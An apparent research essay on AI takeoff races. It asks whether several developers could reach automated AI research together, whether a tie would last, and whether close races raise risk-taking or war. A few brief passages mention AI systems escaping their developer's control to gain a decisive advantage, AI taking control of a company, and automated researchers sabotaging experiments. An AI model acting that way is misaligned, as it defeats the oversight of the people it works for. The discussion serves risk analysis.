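Without publication, perhaps three or four companies would cross the automation threshold in the first year or two. The argument that an open-weight model would greatly increase this number has four premises:

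1. An open-weight developer builds a model that can do nearly all AI research.
2. The developer publishes the weights, and its government lets it.
3. Many other organisations have enough chips to run the model as a research workforce.
4. Those organisations use their chips for AI research.

If all four are true, many organisations could cross the threshold within weeks of publication. They might include companies that had never trained a leading model and governments of countries without an AI industry. Publication would also be irreversible, because nobody can recall the copies.

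The supply of chips limits how many organisations could cross the threshold. If the leading developer owned 10% of the world's AI chips, at most 900 other organisations could each own a hundredth as many. The real number would be much smaller, because ownership is concentrated and many owners would rather rent out their chips or serve customers than do AI research, but even 30 organisations crossing the threshold would be a very different situation from three.

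Chinese developers have commercial reasons to publish their models' weights. Luong (2026) writes in *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, that China has gone "all in" on open AI. Most Chinese laboratories publish their weights, and wide use of the models helps improve them, which attracts more users. Developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models by March 2026.

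These reasons apply less well to a model that can replace a company's researchers, since publishing its weights would let every competitor use it for their own research. Developers of open-weight models already withhold the weights of some of their better models. Epoch lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through the company's own service. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 but withheld those of GPT-5, which it released two days later and which scored nine points higher.

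A developer short of chips has less to lose by publishing its model. It could run only a small AI workforce itself, and the American leaders would already have better models, so publishing would mainly help its weaker rivals. It might publish to win users or to undercut the leaders' prices. Still, developers would most likely publish such a model only after they have a better one, and that delay would add to the lag.

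American rules are unlikely to prevent the publication of open-weight models at present. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* notes that a voluntary White House framework for reviewing models' hacking abilities reportedly does not cover open ones. The Chinese government's attitude matters more, because most of the leading open models come from China. Its support for openness dates from a time when publication spread Chinese technology with little military disadvantage. A model that could automate AI research might look more like a strategic asset, and a government could forbid its release at short notice. The record of past releases is therefore weak evidence about whether governments would allow this one.

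The United States can make models harder for Chinese companies to build, though it cannot forbid those companies to publish them. The Tom's Hardware article *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* describes tighter American rules on Asian data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. It cites a Reuters report that Zhipu, the developer of GLM, delayed releases because it had less access to advanced chips.

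Many observers believe that Chinese developers have kept up partly through distillation, which here means training on the outputs of American models, although several leading Chinese laboratories deny it. American companies now make distillation harder by hiding their models' chains of thought, and in October 2026 Anthropic described stronger defences against it. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that the lag could grow from 3–6 months to 9 months if distillation becomes less effective.

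Raschka's figure of a 93-day lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that this had not happened by December. But the lag can remain short while the gap in ability widens, if the leaders have just made a large advance. Tom's Hardware reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 points on an index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65.

Hacking may show what happens when leading developers withhold an ability. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, or training on another model's outputs, may explain Kimi K3's weakness at difficult attacks. This is plausible because the public versions of American models have safeguards against such requests, which leaves less for a rival to copy. If companies kept their automated researchers for internal use, rivals would have no outputs to copy and would have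 to get the rest of the way to the threshold through their own research or theft.

### Chinese work on self-improving AI

Chinese developers say they are also working to automate AI research. *China races against US for AI’s holy grail* (Chow, 2026) quotes Luo Fuli, who leads development of Xiaomi's MiMo model. In March 2026 she told a state-backed technology forum that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year, and that there was already "an implementable and actionable path" to it. Her audience included policymakers and investors, so she had some incentive to sound optimistic.

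In September, 35 Chinese researchers, some of them from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab, published a roadmap, "The Last AI Built by Humans". The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) describes the roadmap's five levels of self-improvement. At level 1, AI carries out upgrades that people have designed. At level 2, it finds its own weaknesses and decides how to fix them. At levels 3 and 4, it takes over decisions about what to learn next and how to adapt once in use, and at level 5 it can redesign the improvement process itself.

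The researchers sorted 491 papers into these levels. About three quarters belonged to levels 1 and 2, and 29 (5.9%) to level 5. The systems in those 29 papers have not necessarily crossed the automation threshold, because the levels describe which decisions AI makes, not how much of a laboratory's research it does. A small experiment in which AI rewrites its own training procedure might qualify for level 5. The researchers regard sustained improvement over several generations of models as an unsolved problem.

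They consider coding the clearest route to self-improvement because a program can be tested immediately, whereas feedback in robotics and medicine is slower and more expensive. AI research is somewhere in between. A computer can check within seconds whether new training code runs, but finding out whether the code produces a better model requires a training run. Chinese developers need chips for these runs that American export controls are meant to deny them.

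## Whether a tie would last through takeoff

A tie can last in the sense that the lag between two developers stays short, or in the sense that the gap between them in capability and power stays small. The lag can stay short while the gap grows. Suppose a rival follows the leader exactly two months behind, along the curve that Chan and colleagues' central estimates imply. The lag stays at two months, but the leader's software pulls further and further ahead.

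| Months since the leader crossed | Lag | Leader's software compared with the rival's |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 months | 1.3 times as good |
| 9 | 2 months | 1.6 times as good |
| 13 | 2 months | 2.1 times as good |
| 17 | 2 months | 5.9 times as good |

The gap widens because the growth rate keeps rising. If r were exactly 1, the leader's software would stay about 1.3 times as good as the follower's. If r were below 1, the gap would narrow even if the lag stayed at two months. A near-tie would therefore get closer in capability if the acceleration fades, but the leader would pull further ahead in an intelligence explosion.

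### The argument that a small lead becomes decisive

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that one project could pull far ahead even if takeoff was gradual. Many people thought this impossible, because the project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. They often cited Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected the future to resemble the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times as fast. Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's picture and still saw at least a 30% chance that a single project or AI would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

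He began with military history. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and fighter planes could easily shoot down planes built 30 years earlier. He inferred that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years before. If progress ran 10 times as fast, a lead of three years would be enough, and if it ran 100 times as fast, a lead of 0.3 years would be enough.

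A toy model shows how a project could get so far ahead. Each project makes discoveries at its own rate and either publishes or hoards them. It can use its own discoveries and all the published ones. Suppose the leader makes 12 discoveries a month and nine rivals make 10 each. The rivals make 90 in total, but if everybody hoards, the leader still gains two a month on each of them. Published discoveries don't affect the gap, because all ten projects can use them. To pull ahead, the leader only has to outpace the second-best project. The gap grows even faster if discoveries speed up research.

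An AI project that hoards its advances has to limit leaks and still find money. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to increase only a little when research sped up, because the same kinds of people would still work in the same kinds of institutions. He also thought investors, a parent company or a government could support a project for about five years without much revenue, as DeepMind's parent company had done. England tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology secret, but Kokotajlo argued that an entire economy leaks more than a single AI project does.

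Even if all of this is right, a two-month lead would not be decisive. Two months would equal 30 years of industrial progress only if research ran 180 times as fast as before, which is above Kokotajlo's range of 10 to 100 times. In his example, the leader starts a year ahead and its lead shrinks to six months. At the speeds in his range, six months equals 5 to 50 years of progress (he wrote 15 to 150), so that lead passes the 30-year test only if research runs at least 60 times as fast.

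The test is also open to doubt. Kokotajlo had imagined sending the Germany of 1939 back to 1910, and a reader objected that its tanks would have run out of fuel. Another reader pointed out that the 30-year figure came from countries that already made up a sizeable share of the world. By contrast, a project that spent $1 billion a year would be about a hundred-thousandth of the world economy and would have to double about 17 times to match it. Kokotajlo replied that Hernán Cortés had conquered Mexico from a similarly tiny start.

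### Hoarding against selling

In the discussion below the post, Christiano objected that a project that sells its technology can spend the revenue on more research and computing power, so one that hoards its technology will fall behind. He argued that a project would need a large share of the world's spending to have more computing power than all the others together, and would then be more like a coalition of states than a company. Kokotajlo answered that hoarding only has to work for a few years, and that a government could pay for it with taxes. Another participant noted that a company can sell the use of a technology without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine.

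Christiano accepted that a major power could pull ahead technologically and win a war easily, and that this would take less time if progress accelerated, but he doubted that a company could pull ahead in this way. AI companies have since sold access to their models while keeping their best methods secret. This weakens his objection, because a leader can keep its discoveries secret and still earn money from them. The objection would become somewhat stronger again at the automation threshold if companies stopped selling access to their strongest systems.

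Kokotajlo later decided that his argument was wrong, for a reason he thought his critics had missed. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. He compares developers to two identical cars that accelerate onto a highway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If a strong wind provides most of the acceleration, the distance grows only slightly and the gap in seconds shrinks a lot. The wind stands for published discoveries, which push every developer forward.

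Suppose the leader starts three years ahead, and progress then becomes ten times as fast. If each developer relies on its own discoveries, the rival stays three years behind, and that gap grows to equal 30 years of progress at the old pace. If the whole acceleration comes from shared discoveries, the leader is ahead by only three years of progress at the old pace, which the rival can now make up in under four months.

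How long a tie in capability lasts therefore depends on how much of the acceleration is private. Automated research inside a company that publishes little is mostly private, so it would do little to speed up rivals. The lag in time would then stay roughly constant and the gap in capability would widen, as in the table above. Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain a decisive advantage.

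### Doubts about a decisive advantage

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that even an intelligence explosion would let the leader dominate its rivals. If capability rises in many small steps, AI at level 30 might dominate AI at level 15 but not AI at level 29. Military strength also requires large numbers of weapons, which a country may not be able to build quickly if robotics lags behind software.

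A rival that falls behind can also act against the leader. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level scale of computer security on which only the top level can withstand the most capable states, and they put AI companies at level 2 or 3. A state could steal the leader's model, sabotage its data centres or even bomb them. Each theft would bring the thief close to the leader again, provided it had the chips and skills to use the model. Better security would prevent these thefts, and automated researchers might help to provide it.

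Their main answer to the intelligence explosion is that somebody has to stay in control of the leading AI, and a fast takeoff makes losing control more likely. This is a good reason for a government not to count on winning a race, but not a reason to expect a lasting tie, because AI systems that escaped the leader's control could hold the decisive advantage themselves.

### Equal AI and unequal economies

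Two countries with equally good AI could still grow apart if one of them used it more widely. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, models two competing blocs, a leader and a follower. A decisive economic advantage exists when feedback keeps widening an initial lead, so that the follower cannot restore the balance in any useful amount of time. With the symbols changed to avoid confusion with Chan and colleagues' equation, the model is

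dq/dt = a·q + b·u

du/dt = c·u + k·q − s·max(u − h, 0)

dh/dt = e·h + m·y

where q, u and h are the leader's advantages in the quality of its AI, in how widely it uses AI, and in hardware. All are logarithms, as is the income gap y, which depends on q, u and the two blocs' capital. A negative a, c or e means that a gap tends to close by itself, for example through imitation. The other parameters measure how much the use of AI improves it (b), how much better AI increases its use (k), how strongly a hardware shortage limits use (s), and how much extra income goes into hardware (m). When hardware is short, h replaces u in the first equation. Each equation also has a constant for the leader's head start, which lasts between 3 and 24 months and then fades.

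If hardware is plentiful and both a and c are negative, a lead dies out only when a·c is greater than b·k. For example, if the gaps in quality and use would each close at 20% a year, a·c is 0.04. If b and k are both slightly above 0.2, b·k is greater than 0.04, so the lead grows.

Nobody knows the true parameter values, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn from wide ranges. The blocs converged in about a fifth of them. In about half, the leader became 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years. Even with a three-month head start, this happened in 39% or 46% of runs, depending on how quickly investment responded. With a two-year head start, it happened in 58% or 62%.

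However, these percentages depend heavily on the ranges. Sytsma drew *a* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so a lead in AI quality was self-reinforcing by assumption in about five-eighths of the runs. Those runs produced 96% of the 100-fold gaps. The upper limit of 0.50 comes from a calculation in which only the leader has automated AI research. In a parallel takeoff the follower has it too, so the most explosive runs describe a lone takeoff better than a near-tie.

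The other 82 runs that reached a 100-fold gap are more relevant to a tie. In these runs, a lead in quality would fade on its own, but the leader earns more by using AI, buys more hardware, uses AI more widely, and improves it through use. All but two of these runs depended on reinvestment in hardware. In a summary also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma gives a median of about 14.5 years for a 100-fold gap to develop this way, compared with about 10 when AI quality is self-reinforcing.

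Christiano thought a developer that hoarded its AI would fall behind those that sold theirs and reinvested the proceeds. In Sytsma's model, the same process can destroy the balance between blocs, because the bloc that uses AI most can also spend the most on hardware.

The tie in capability doesn't last in these runs either, because the leader keeps learning from wider use. If b were zero and a lead in quality tended to fade, all the gaps would eventually close within Sytsma's ranges. The model therefore shows how countries that start with equal AI could grow apart, but not how one could dominate permanently while their AI stayed equal.

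A follower has a better chance of stopping this slower divergence. Sytsma simulated a strong response to a fivefold income gap, with measures to slow the leader's research and hardware purchases. The response prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of runs without self-reinforcing AI quality, but in only 12% of runs with it.

The model leaves out alliances, military power and loss of control over AI, and assumes that AI can replace any human worker. It also assumes that catching up gets no easier as the gap widens. Sytsma notes that without this last assumption, fewer runs would diverge, and the gap would stop growing at some very large size.

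### Coalitions

If one developer pulled ahead, the others could combine against it. Kokotajlo doubted that this would work, because they would have to pool their research and keep it from the leader, and a large group leaks more than a single organisation. He instead expected two or three coalitions of similar strength, which would still be a balance of power.

Coalitions may also form too slowly. European states needed seven coalitions and 23 years to defeat revolutionary and Napoleonic France, whereas a takeoff might last 17 months. But a coalition does not have to match the leader's research if it controls something the leader needs. The Netherlands and Taiwan could refuse to supply lithography machines and chips. This would slow the leader's hardware growth, but its existing chips would keep working and its software could keep improving.

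### Nuclear deterrence

Nuclear weapons could preserve a balance of power between states even if the gap in AI became large. A country that can still destroy its enemy's cities after suffering a first strike does not need equal forces. For decades China had only a few dozen missiles that could reach the United States, which had thousands of warheads. A strike that destroyed 95% of an arsenal of 300 warheads would leave 15, enough to kill millions of people.

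Advanced AI might make a nearly perfect first strike possible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how it could locate missiles and submarines, or control swarms of weapons that disable an enemy's command systems. Even the belief that a rival had such abilities could undermine deterrence. Deterrence might therefore survive a small gap in AI for most of a takeoff and then fail rather suddenly, once the leader could find nearly all the follower's weapons.

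Deterrence also does little to prevent peaceful forms of dominance. A government would hardly start a nuclear war because its rival's economy had grown faster, so the 100-fold income gap in Sytsma's model could develop while the nuclear balance stayed stable.

### Attack and defence

The danger to a follower also depends on whether better AI helps attackers or defenders more. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, studied simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks. In both, further investment by both sides favours the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high. For instance, a small army leaves gaps in a long border that a large enough army could fill.

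A simple calculation shows why this could happen in cyberattacks. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side has the same independent chance p of finding any given flaw. The attacker can use only flaws that it has found and the defender has missed, which on average number

100 · p · (1 − p)

There are 9 such flaws if p is 10%, 25 if p is 50%, and about 1 if p is 99%. An article in War on the Rocks explains that, in the long run, a defender who finds every flaw leaves nothing to exploit.

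Very capable AI could therefore make a gap between rivals less dangerous, but only if the follower's AI is also very capable. If a system has 100 flaws, and the attacker has a 99% chance of finding each one while the defender has a 90% chance, about ten remain usable on average. If both have a 99% chance, there is still a 63% chance that at least one remains, and one may be enough. The defender must also keep searching, because new software brings new flaws.

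The period before defence gains the advantage could do serious harm, which *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* does not address. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a strong advantage and worst when offence has an intermediate advantage, because at that level they need large arsenals to deter attacks, and any wars they fight are large.

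### Two powers or several

Political scientists have long disagreed about whether a balance of power is steadier with two great powers or with more. Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer argued in 1964 that it is steadier with more. Four powers form six pairs, while two form only one, so a quarrel between any two of the four is less likely to divide them all into two camps. Each power also has less attention for any one rival and less reason to see another's new weapons as aimed only at itself.

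Kenneth Waltz argued for two in an article the same year and in his 1979 book *Theory of International Politics*. Each of two powers knows who its main opponent is, watches it closely, and responds by building up its own strength. In a larger group, governments may misjudge who will side with whom, or leave others to resist a dangerous state.

A takeoff creates problems for both theories. In Waltz's two-power system, the second power has to restore the balance mainly by its own efforts, which it may be unable to do if the leader's growth rate is higher and still rising. Among four powers, the other three could combine against the leader, but if their attention is as divided as Deutsch and Singer supposed, they might not notice its acceleration in time. Deutsch and Singer also expected systems of several powers to lose members in the long run, because great powers would disappear more often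 than new ones emerged. In a takeoff, this could happen within a few years.

The Cold War is the only modern case of a world with two dominant powers. They never fought a direct war, but both had nuclear weapons for most of that time, so the number of powers may not be what prevented one. The Cold War ended after the Soviet economy had fallen far behind and the country broke up, which shows that a balance can fail without either side defeating the other in war.

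The number of powers can differ from the number of leading companies. If three American companies and one Chinese company are in a near-tie, there may be only two powers, as long as each government can control the companies on its territory.

### Companies under one government

Companies in one country have no nuclear deterrent to preserve a balance between them, but their government stops them from attacking one another. The law protects a weaker company's data centres and money from a stronger rival. It also protects the leader's trade secrets, which makes it illegal for weaker companies to catch up by stealing its model. Competition law can prevent the leader from buying its rivals, but it may also prevent those rivals from merging or coordinating against the leader.

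Reinvestment could widen the gap between companies, much as it does between the blocs in Sytsma's model, because a company with more customers can buy more chips. A government could limit this by making the leader share its technology or by giving other companies access to public computing power. It could also end a tie deliberately by giving one company the others' data centres, an option the White House prepares in *AI 2027*.

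The government might also lose the ability to intervene. In his later review, Kokotajlo worried that a company would use advanced AI to gain control of the government through lobbying, political campaigns and underhand methods, rather than by fighting a war against the United States. He usually imagined that the company's own AI systems would already have taken control of the company. A company that controlled the government could use it against competitors, even if its AI was only slightly better than theirs.

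## Whether a closer race leads developers to take more risk

If safety work takes time, a developer with a rival close behind has a reason to skip some of it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model in which the chance of disaster can depend on the gap between the two best teams. The political scientist Robert Trager and several co-authors later changed some of its assumptions, and in one of their models a tie can be safer than a gap.

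### The original model

Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

c − s

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

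A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. µ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is 0.1, dropping all precautions helps a team ten times as much as the largest possible advantage in capability.

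Suppose there are two teams, they know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only with a safety level below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth almost s − Δ to the follower, because its AI would work with about that probability. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)·s. The follower therefore has no reason to overtake if

s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)·s, or s ≤ Δ/e

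The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ is larger than e. While Δ is smaller than e, the follower's safety level is lower than the leader's by Δ. This puts the follower just behind the leader, so the leader would lose if it took any more precautions.

With an enmity of 0.5, the results are as follows.

| Leader's advantage (Δ) | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
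|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 1 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0 | 0 | 100% |

When the gap is 0.4 and the leader's safety level is 0.8, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.4, but it gets the same payoff (half of 0.8) from letting the leader win. When the gap is 0.05, the follower would overtake any leader with a safety level above 0.1. In an exact tie, both teams drop all precautions, although this makes disaster certain. Neither team can prevent the disaster by being careful alone, because the careless team would then win and cause it anyway.

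Since Δ is a gap in capability, the same lag could mean a small Δ early in a takeoff and a large one later.

### What the teams know, and how many there are

Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know only their own capability, and teams that do not even know that. Their formulas give these average chances of disaster in two illustrative settings.

| What each team knows | e = 1, µ = 2: two teams | Five teams | e = 0.5, µ = 1: two teams | Five teams |
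|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 42% | 67% |

A race is safest when teams don't know whether they are strong or weak. A team in that position can't tell whether cutting corners would change the result, and if it cut them, it would run the extra risk even in a race it was going to win anyway.

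Knowing rivals' capabilities can make a race safer or more dangerous. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when it is weak, so the danger comes mainly from races in which every team is weak. When capabilities are public, even a very strong team takes large risks if its rival is nearly as strong. In the table's first setting with two teams, the danger is greater when capabilities are public than when each team knows only its own. The reverse is true in the other setting, where enmity is lower and capability matters less.

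A near-tie increases the danger only if the teams know about it. Two strong teams that were level but didn't know it would both be careful.

Extra teams usually increase the risk. When capabilities are public, they do this by narrowing the gap between the best two teams, which averages µ/(n + 1) for n teams. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. If e is 0.5 and µ is 6, the chance of disaster falls from 2.1% with two teams to 0.5% with five, because it is unlikely that all five are weak.

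*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the number of competitors, using a different model in which companies divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, the industry spends a larger share of its resources on speed when more companies are in the race.

### When a small lead does not guarantee victory

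In the original model, a team that is ahead by a hair wins for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. They keep the rest of the model, with two states as the competitors, but the chance that state 1 wins is now

1 / (1 + exp(−m·(k₁ − k₂)))

where k is a state's capability minus its safety level. The number m is the decisiveness of the race. When m is low, luck matters a lot, and as m grows without limit the model turns back into the original one.

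This changes what happens in an exact tie. Suppose both states choose safety s, so each wins half the time. If one of them reduces its safety by a small amount d, its chance of winning rises by m·d/4, and winning instead of losing is worth e·s. But its own technology is now less likely to work, which costs it d/2 on average. The gain and the cost balance at

s = 2/(m·e)

or at complete safety if this is more than 1. The table uses an enmity of 0.9.

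| Decisiveness (m) | Chance that a net lead of 0.1 wins | Safety level in an exact tie | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 1 | 0% |
| 5 | 62% | 0.44 | 56% |
| 20 | 88% | 0.11 | 89% |
| No limit | 100% | 0 | 100% |

A tie is harmless if luck matters enough, because a state then barely improves its chance of winning by cutting corners on safety. Disaster is certain in a tie only if we assume that the slightest advantage decides the race.

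The same assumption explains why Armstrong and colleagues found that public information was so dangerous when enmity was high. Two states that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and cut corners. In one example (µ = 1.44, e = 0.9), Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is riskier than private information only if m is above about 6, where a net lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. In less decisive races, states that know they are close cut fewer corners, while states that know only their own capability still have to allow for the possibility that their rival is close. Knowing neither side's capability is never riskier than knowing only one's own.

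*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier draft by Emery, Park and Trager (2022), suggests that the race to automate AI research would be more decisive if developers mainly scaled up known methods, and less decisive if nobody knew which algorithm would work. An intelligence explosion should also make the race more decisive, because even a small lead would keep growing. Telling developers that they are level would then do the most harm.

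What AI companies know about one another falls between private and public information, because they can test rivals' released models but can only guess how capable the internal ones are. An outside audit like METR's at Anthropic gives rivals a better idea of where they stand, which might reassure a company that is well ahead and alarm one that is level with its competitors.

The Cold War examples that Emery-Xu and colleagues use to illustrate their results fit their model only loosely. They treat the missile gap as a case of dangerous secrecy and the satellite race as a case of dangerous openness. In both, a government that thought it was behind spent more and hurried, whereas the model is about building a less safe technology.

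### The danger from a follower

In the original model, a follower that is far behind is harmless because it cannot win. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a working draft, gives the follower a chance to win at any time. Two states gradually learn about a technology and decide in each period whether to use it or wait. Using the most powerful version a state can build is riskier than using a simpler version that it understands well. In one example, each attempt to use the powerful version has an 11% chance of causing a disaster, compared with 1% for the simpler one. A state that masters the technology completely can use it without risk.

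A follower that is one step behind can use its technology only at an 11% risk. If it dreads losing and its crude technology has a reasonable chance of winning, it takes that risk. If it caught up, it could get the same performance at a 1% risk, so in this case the race is safer when the two states are level. If there is little enmity between them, or the crude technology is unlikely to work, the follower waits. The danger then rises when it catches up, because both states use the technology before they have mastered it.

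A near-tie at the automation threshold could lead developers to take more risk or less. A rival two months behind may think it can still win, but not by being careful. That would make it dangerous, especially if it is a hostile state. However, *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) points out that companies may delay using AI to learn from a rival's experience. A follower that expected to see the leader's accidents within weeks would have a reason to wait.

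An experiment gives some support to the idea that followers take more risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people choose repeatedly between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices paid more immediately but increased the chance of a setback for a player who won or tied. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The players did not know when the race would end, though it lasted at least five rounds.

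Fernández Domingos and Han found nothing in the analyses they had planned in advance. People chose Unsafe about as often at a maximum risk of 60% as at 90%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in the decisions of 338 participants. The most robust was that people were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. If both players had just chosen Safe, a player who was ahead was less likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, being ahead did not make them more careful.

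The setback also threatened only the player who took the risk, whereas in the models a disaster hurts everyone. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have been more careful without one.

### How well the assumptions fit AI

In the original model, the leader's safety level depends on the gap divided by the enmity (Δ/e), so halving the enmity raises it as much as doubling the gap. At a gap of 0.05, reducing enmity from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the leader's safety level from 0.1 to 0.5. Enmity in this sense is probably lower between American AI companies than between rival states, which have more to lose by coming second. A close race between the United States and China is therefore more worrying than an equally close one between OpenAI and Anthropic. The difference would shrink if the companies came to believe that the first to automate its research would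 win everything.

The models also assume that safety work slows development. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) claims that it is faster and easier to develop artificial general intelligence without regard for safety. That is plausible for months of testing, or for monitoring that slows down automated researchers. But some safety work makes AI more useful. Training chatbots on human judgements of their answers, a method that safety researchers helped to develop, made them much better at following instructions. A developer would also want to know that its automated researchers were not sabotaging their experiments. Competition gives companies no reason to skip work like this, so the models apply only to safety work that slows a developer down more than it helps.

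A leader with time to spare might not use it for safety. In the original model, safety is the only use for that time, because extra speed is worthless to a team already certain to win. A real company could instead extend its lead or earn more money. The record is mixed. OpenAI was well ahead when it finished training GPT-4, and waited 218 days before releasing it. But Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany was clearly losing the war.

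Extra resources have a similarly uncertain effect on safety. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, extra resources always bring powerful AI sooner, but whether they make it safer depends on the size of the market. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that they are more likely to improve safety when there are few companies.

Safer technology can also lead developers to take more risk. In one example from Stafford and colleagues, with one state ahead and enmity set at 0.3, both states use their most powerful version of the technology immediately if the chance of disaster per attempt is below about 17%, and both wait if it is above about 20%. A safety improvement that reduced the chance from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall.

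In the original model, only the winner's precautions affect the risk of disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that if the loser can also cause a disaster, both sides take fewer precautions, because each benefits less from its own care.

### Evidence from AI companies

OpenAI's Charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), expresses concern about a race late in AI development "without time for adequate safety precautions". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) claims that competitive pressure of this kind is already common, and that companies often cut planned safety evaluations short after a competitor announces a breakthrough.

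In the best-known case, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to evaluate its newest models, compared with the six months testers had for GPT-4. People familiar with the process blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that automated tests and other efficiencies had made the work faster.

The timing fits the original model, since OpenAI had a long lead in 2023 and close rivals in 2025. But companies also release models much more often now, and a model that differs less from its predecessor may need less testing. Automation could also have saved time, as OpenAI said, though it would hardly help testers who need weeks to discover what a model can do.

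In the same month, OpenAI revised its rules for dangerous capabilities. The new rules allow it to relax some safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to check first that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The rules explicitly link OpenAI's safeguards to its rivals' behaviour, but they are not evidence that OpenAI has relaxed any. The condition also concerns a rival's safeguards rather than how close the rival is in the race. Similarly, people in the experiment reacted most reliably to an opponent's Unsafe choice.

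OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in 2026 while in a close race, and Anthropic may have held Fable back for almost four months. These cases count against the prediction that closely matched developers will abandon nearly all precautions. A close race could still make developers somewhat less cautious, because the pauses might have been longer without a close rival.

Showing that rivals lead companies to take more risk would require knowing what the companies would have done without them. One could compare the testing time a company planned before a rival's announcement with the time it actually allowed afterwards, and make the same comparison for launches with no such announcement, but companies do not routinely publish those plans. Their leaders do say that competition makes them go faster than they would like. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Demis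 Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who both said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if every competitor joined. They may well mean it, but a company that would have moved just as fast without competitors would also have a reason to blame them.

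## Whether parity between AI powers makes war more likely

A state with a rival close behind can cut corners, as a company can, but it can also attack. Political scientists have long disagreed about whether equally powerful states are more likely to fight than unequal ones. According to balance-of-power theory, parity deters war because neither side can expect an easy victory, but according to power-transition theory, the largest wars happen near parity, when a rising state finally has a chance of beating the leading one.

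### Two theories and their evidence

A. F. K. Organski introduced power-transition theory in his 1958 textbook *World Politics*. He described an international order in which one dominant state and its allies make the rules to suit themselves. While that state is far stronger than any other, it gets what it wants without fighting, and nobody dares to attack it. War becomes likely when a challenger that dislikes the rules grows strong enough to overturn them. A challenger that is content with the rules can overtake the leader peacefully, as the United States overtook Britain in the late nineteenth century.

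Balance-of-power theorists worry more about the strong state. It can attack its neighbours easily, so they arm themselves or form alliances until an attack is no longer worthwhile. Waltz's version of the theory mainly predicts that such balances will form. The claim that they also keep the peace goes further, and states have sometimes gone to war to restore a balance.

In *The War Ledger* (1980), Organski and Jacek Kugler tested the transition theory on pairs of leading powers, in periods of about 20 years from the 1860s to the 1970s. They measured power by national output and treated two states as equal if the weaker had at least 80% of the stronger's. In later work on the theory, parity also ends once the challenger is 20% ahead.

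| Relative power of the pair | Cases without war | Cases with war |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 4 | 0 |
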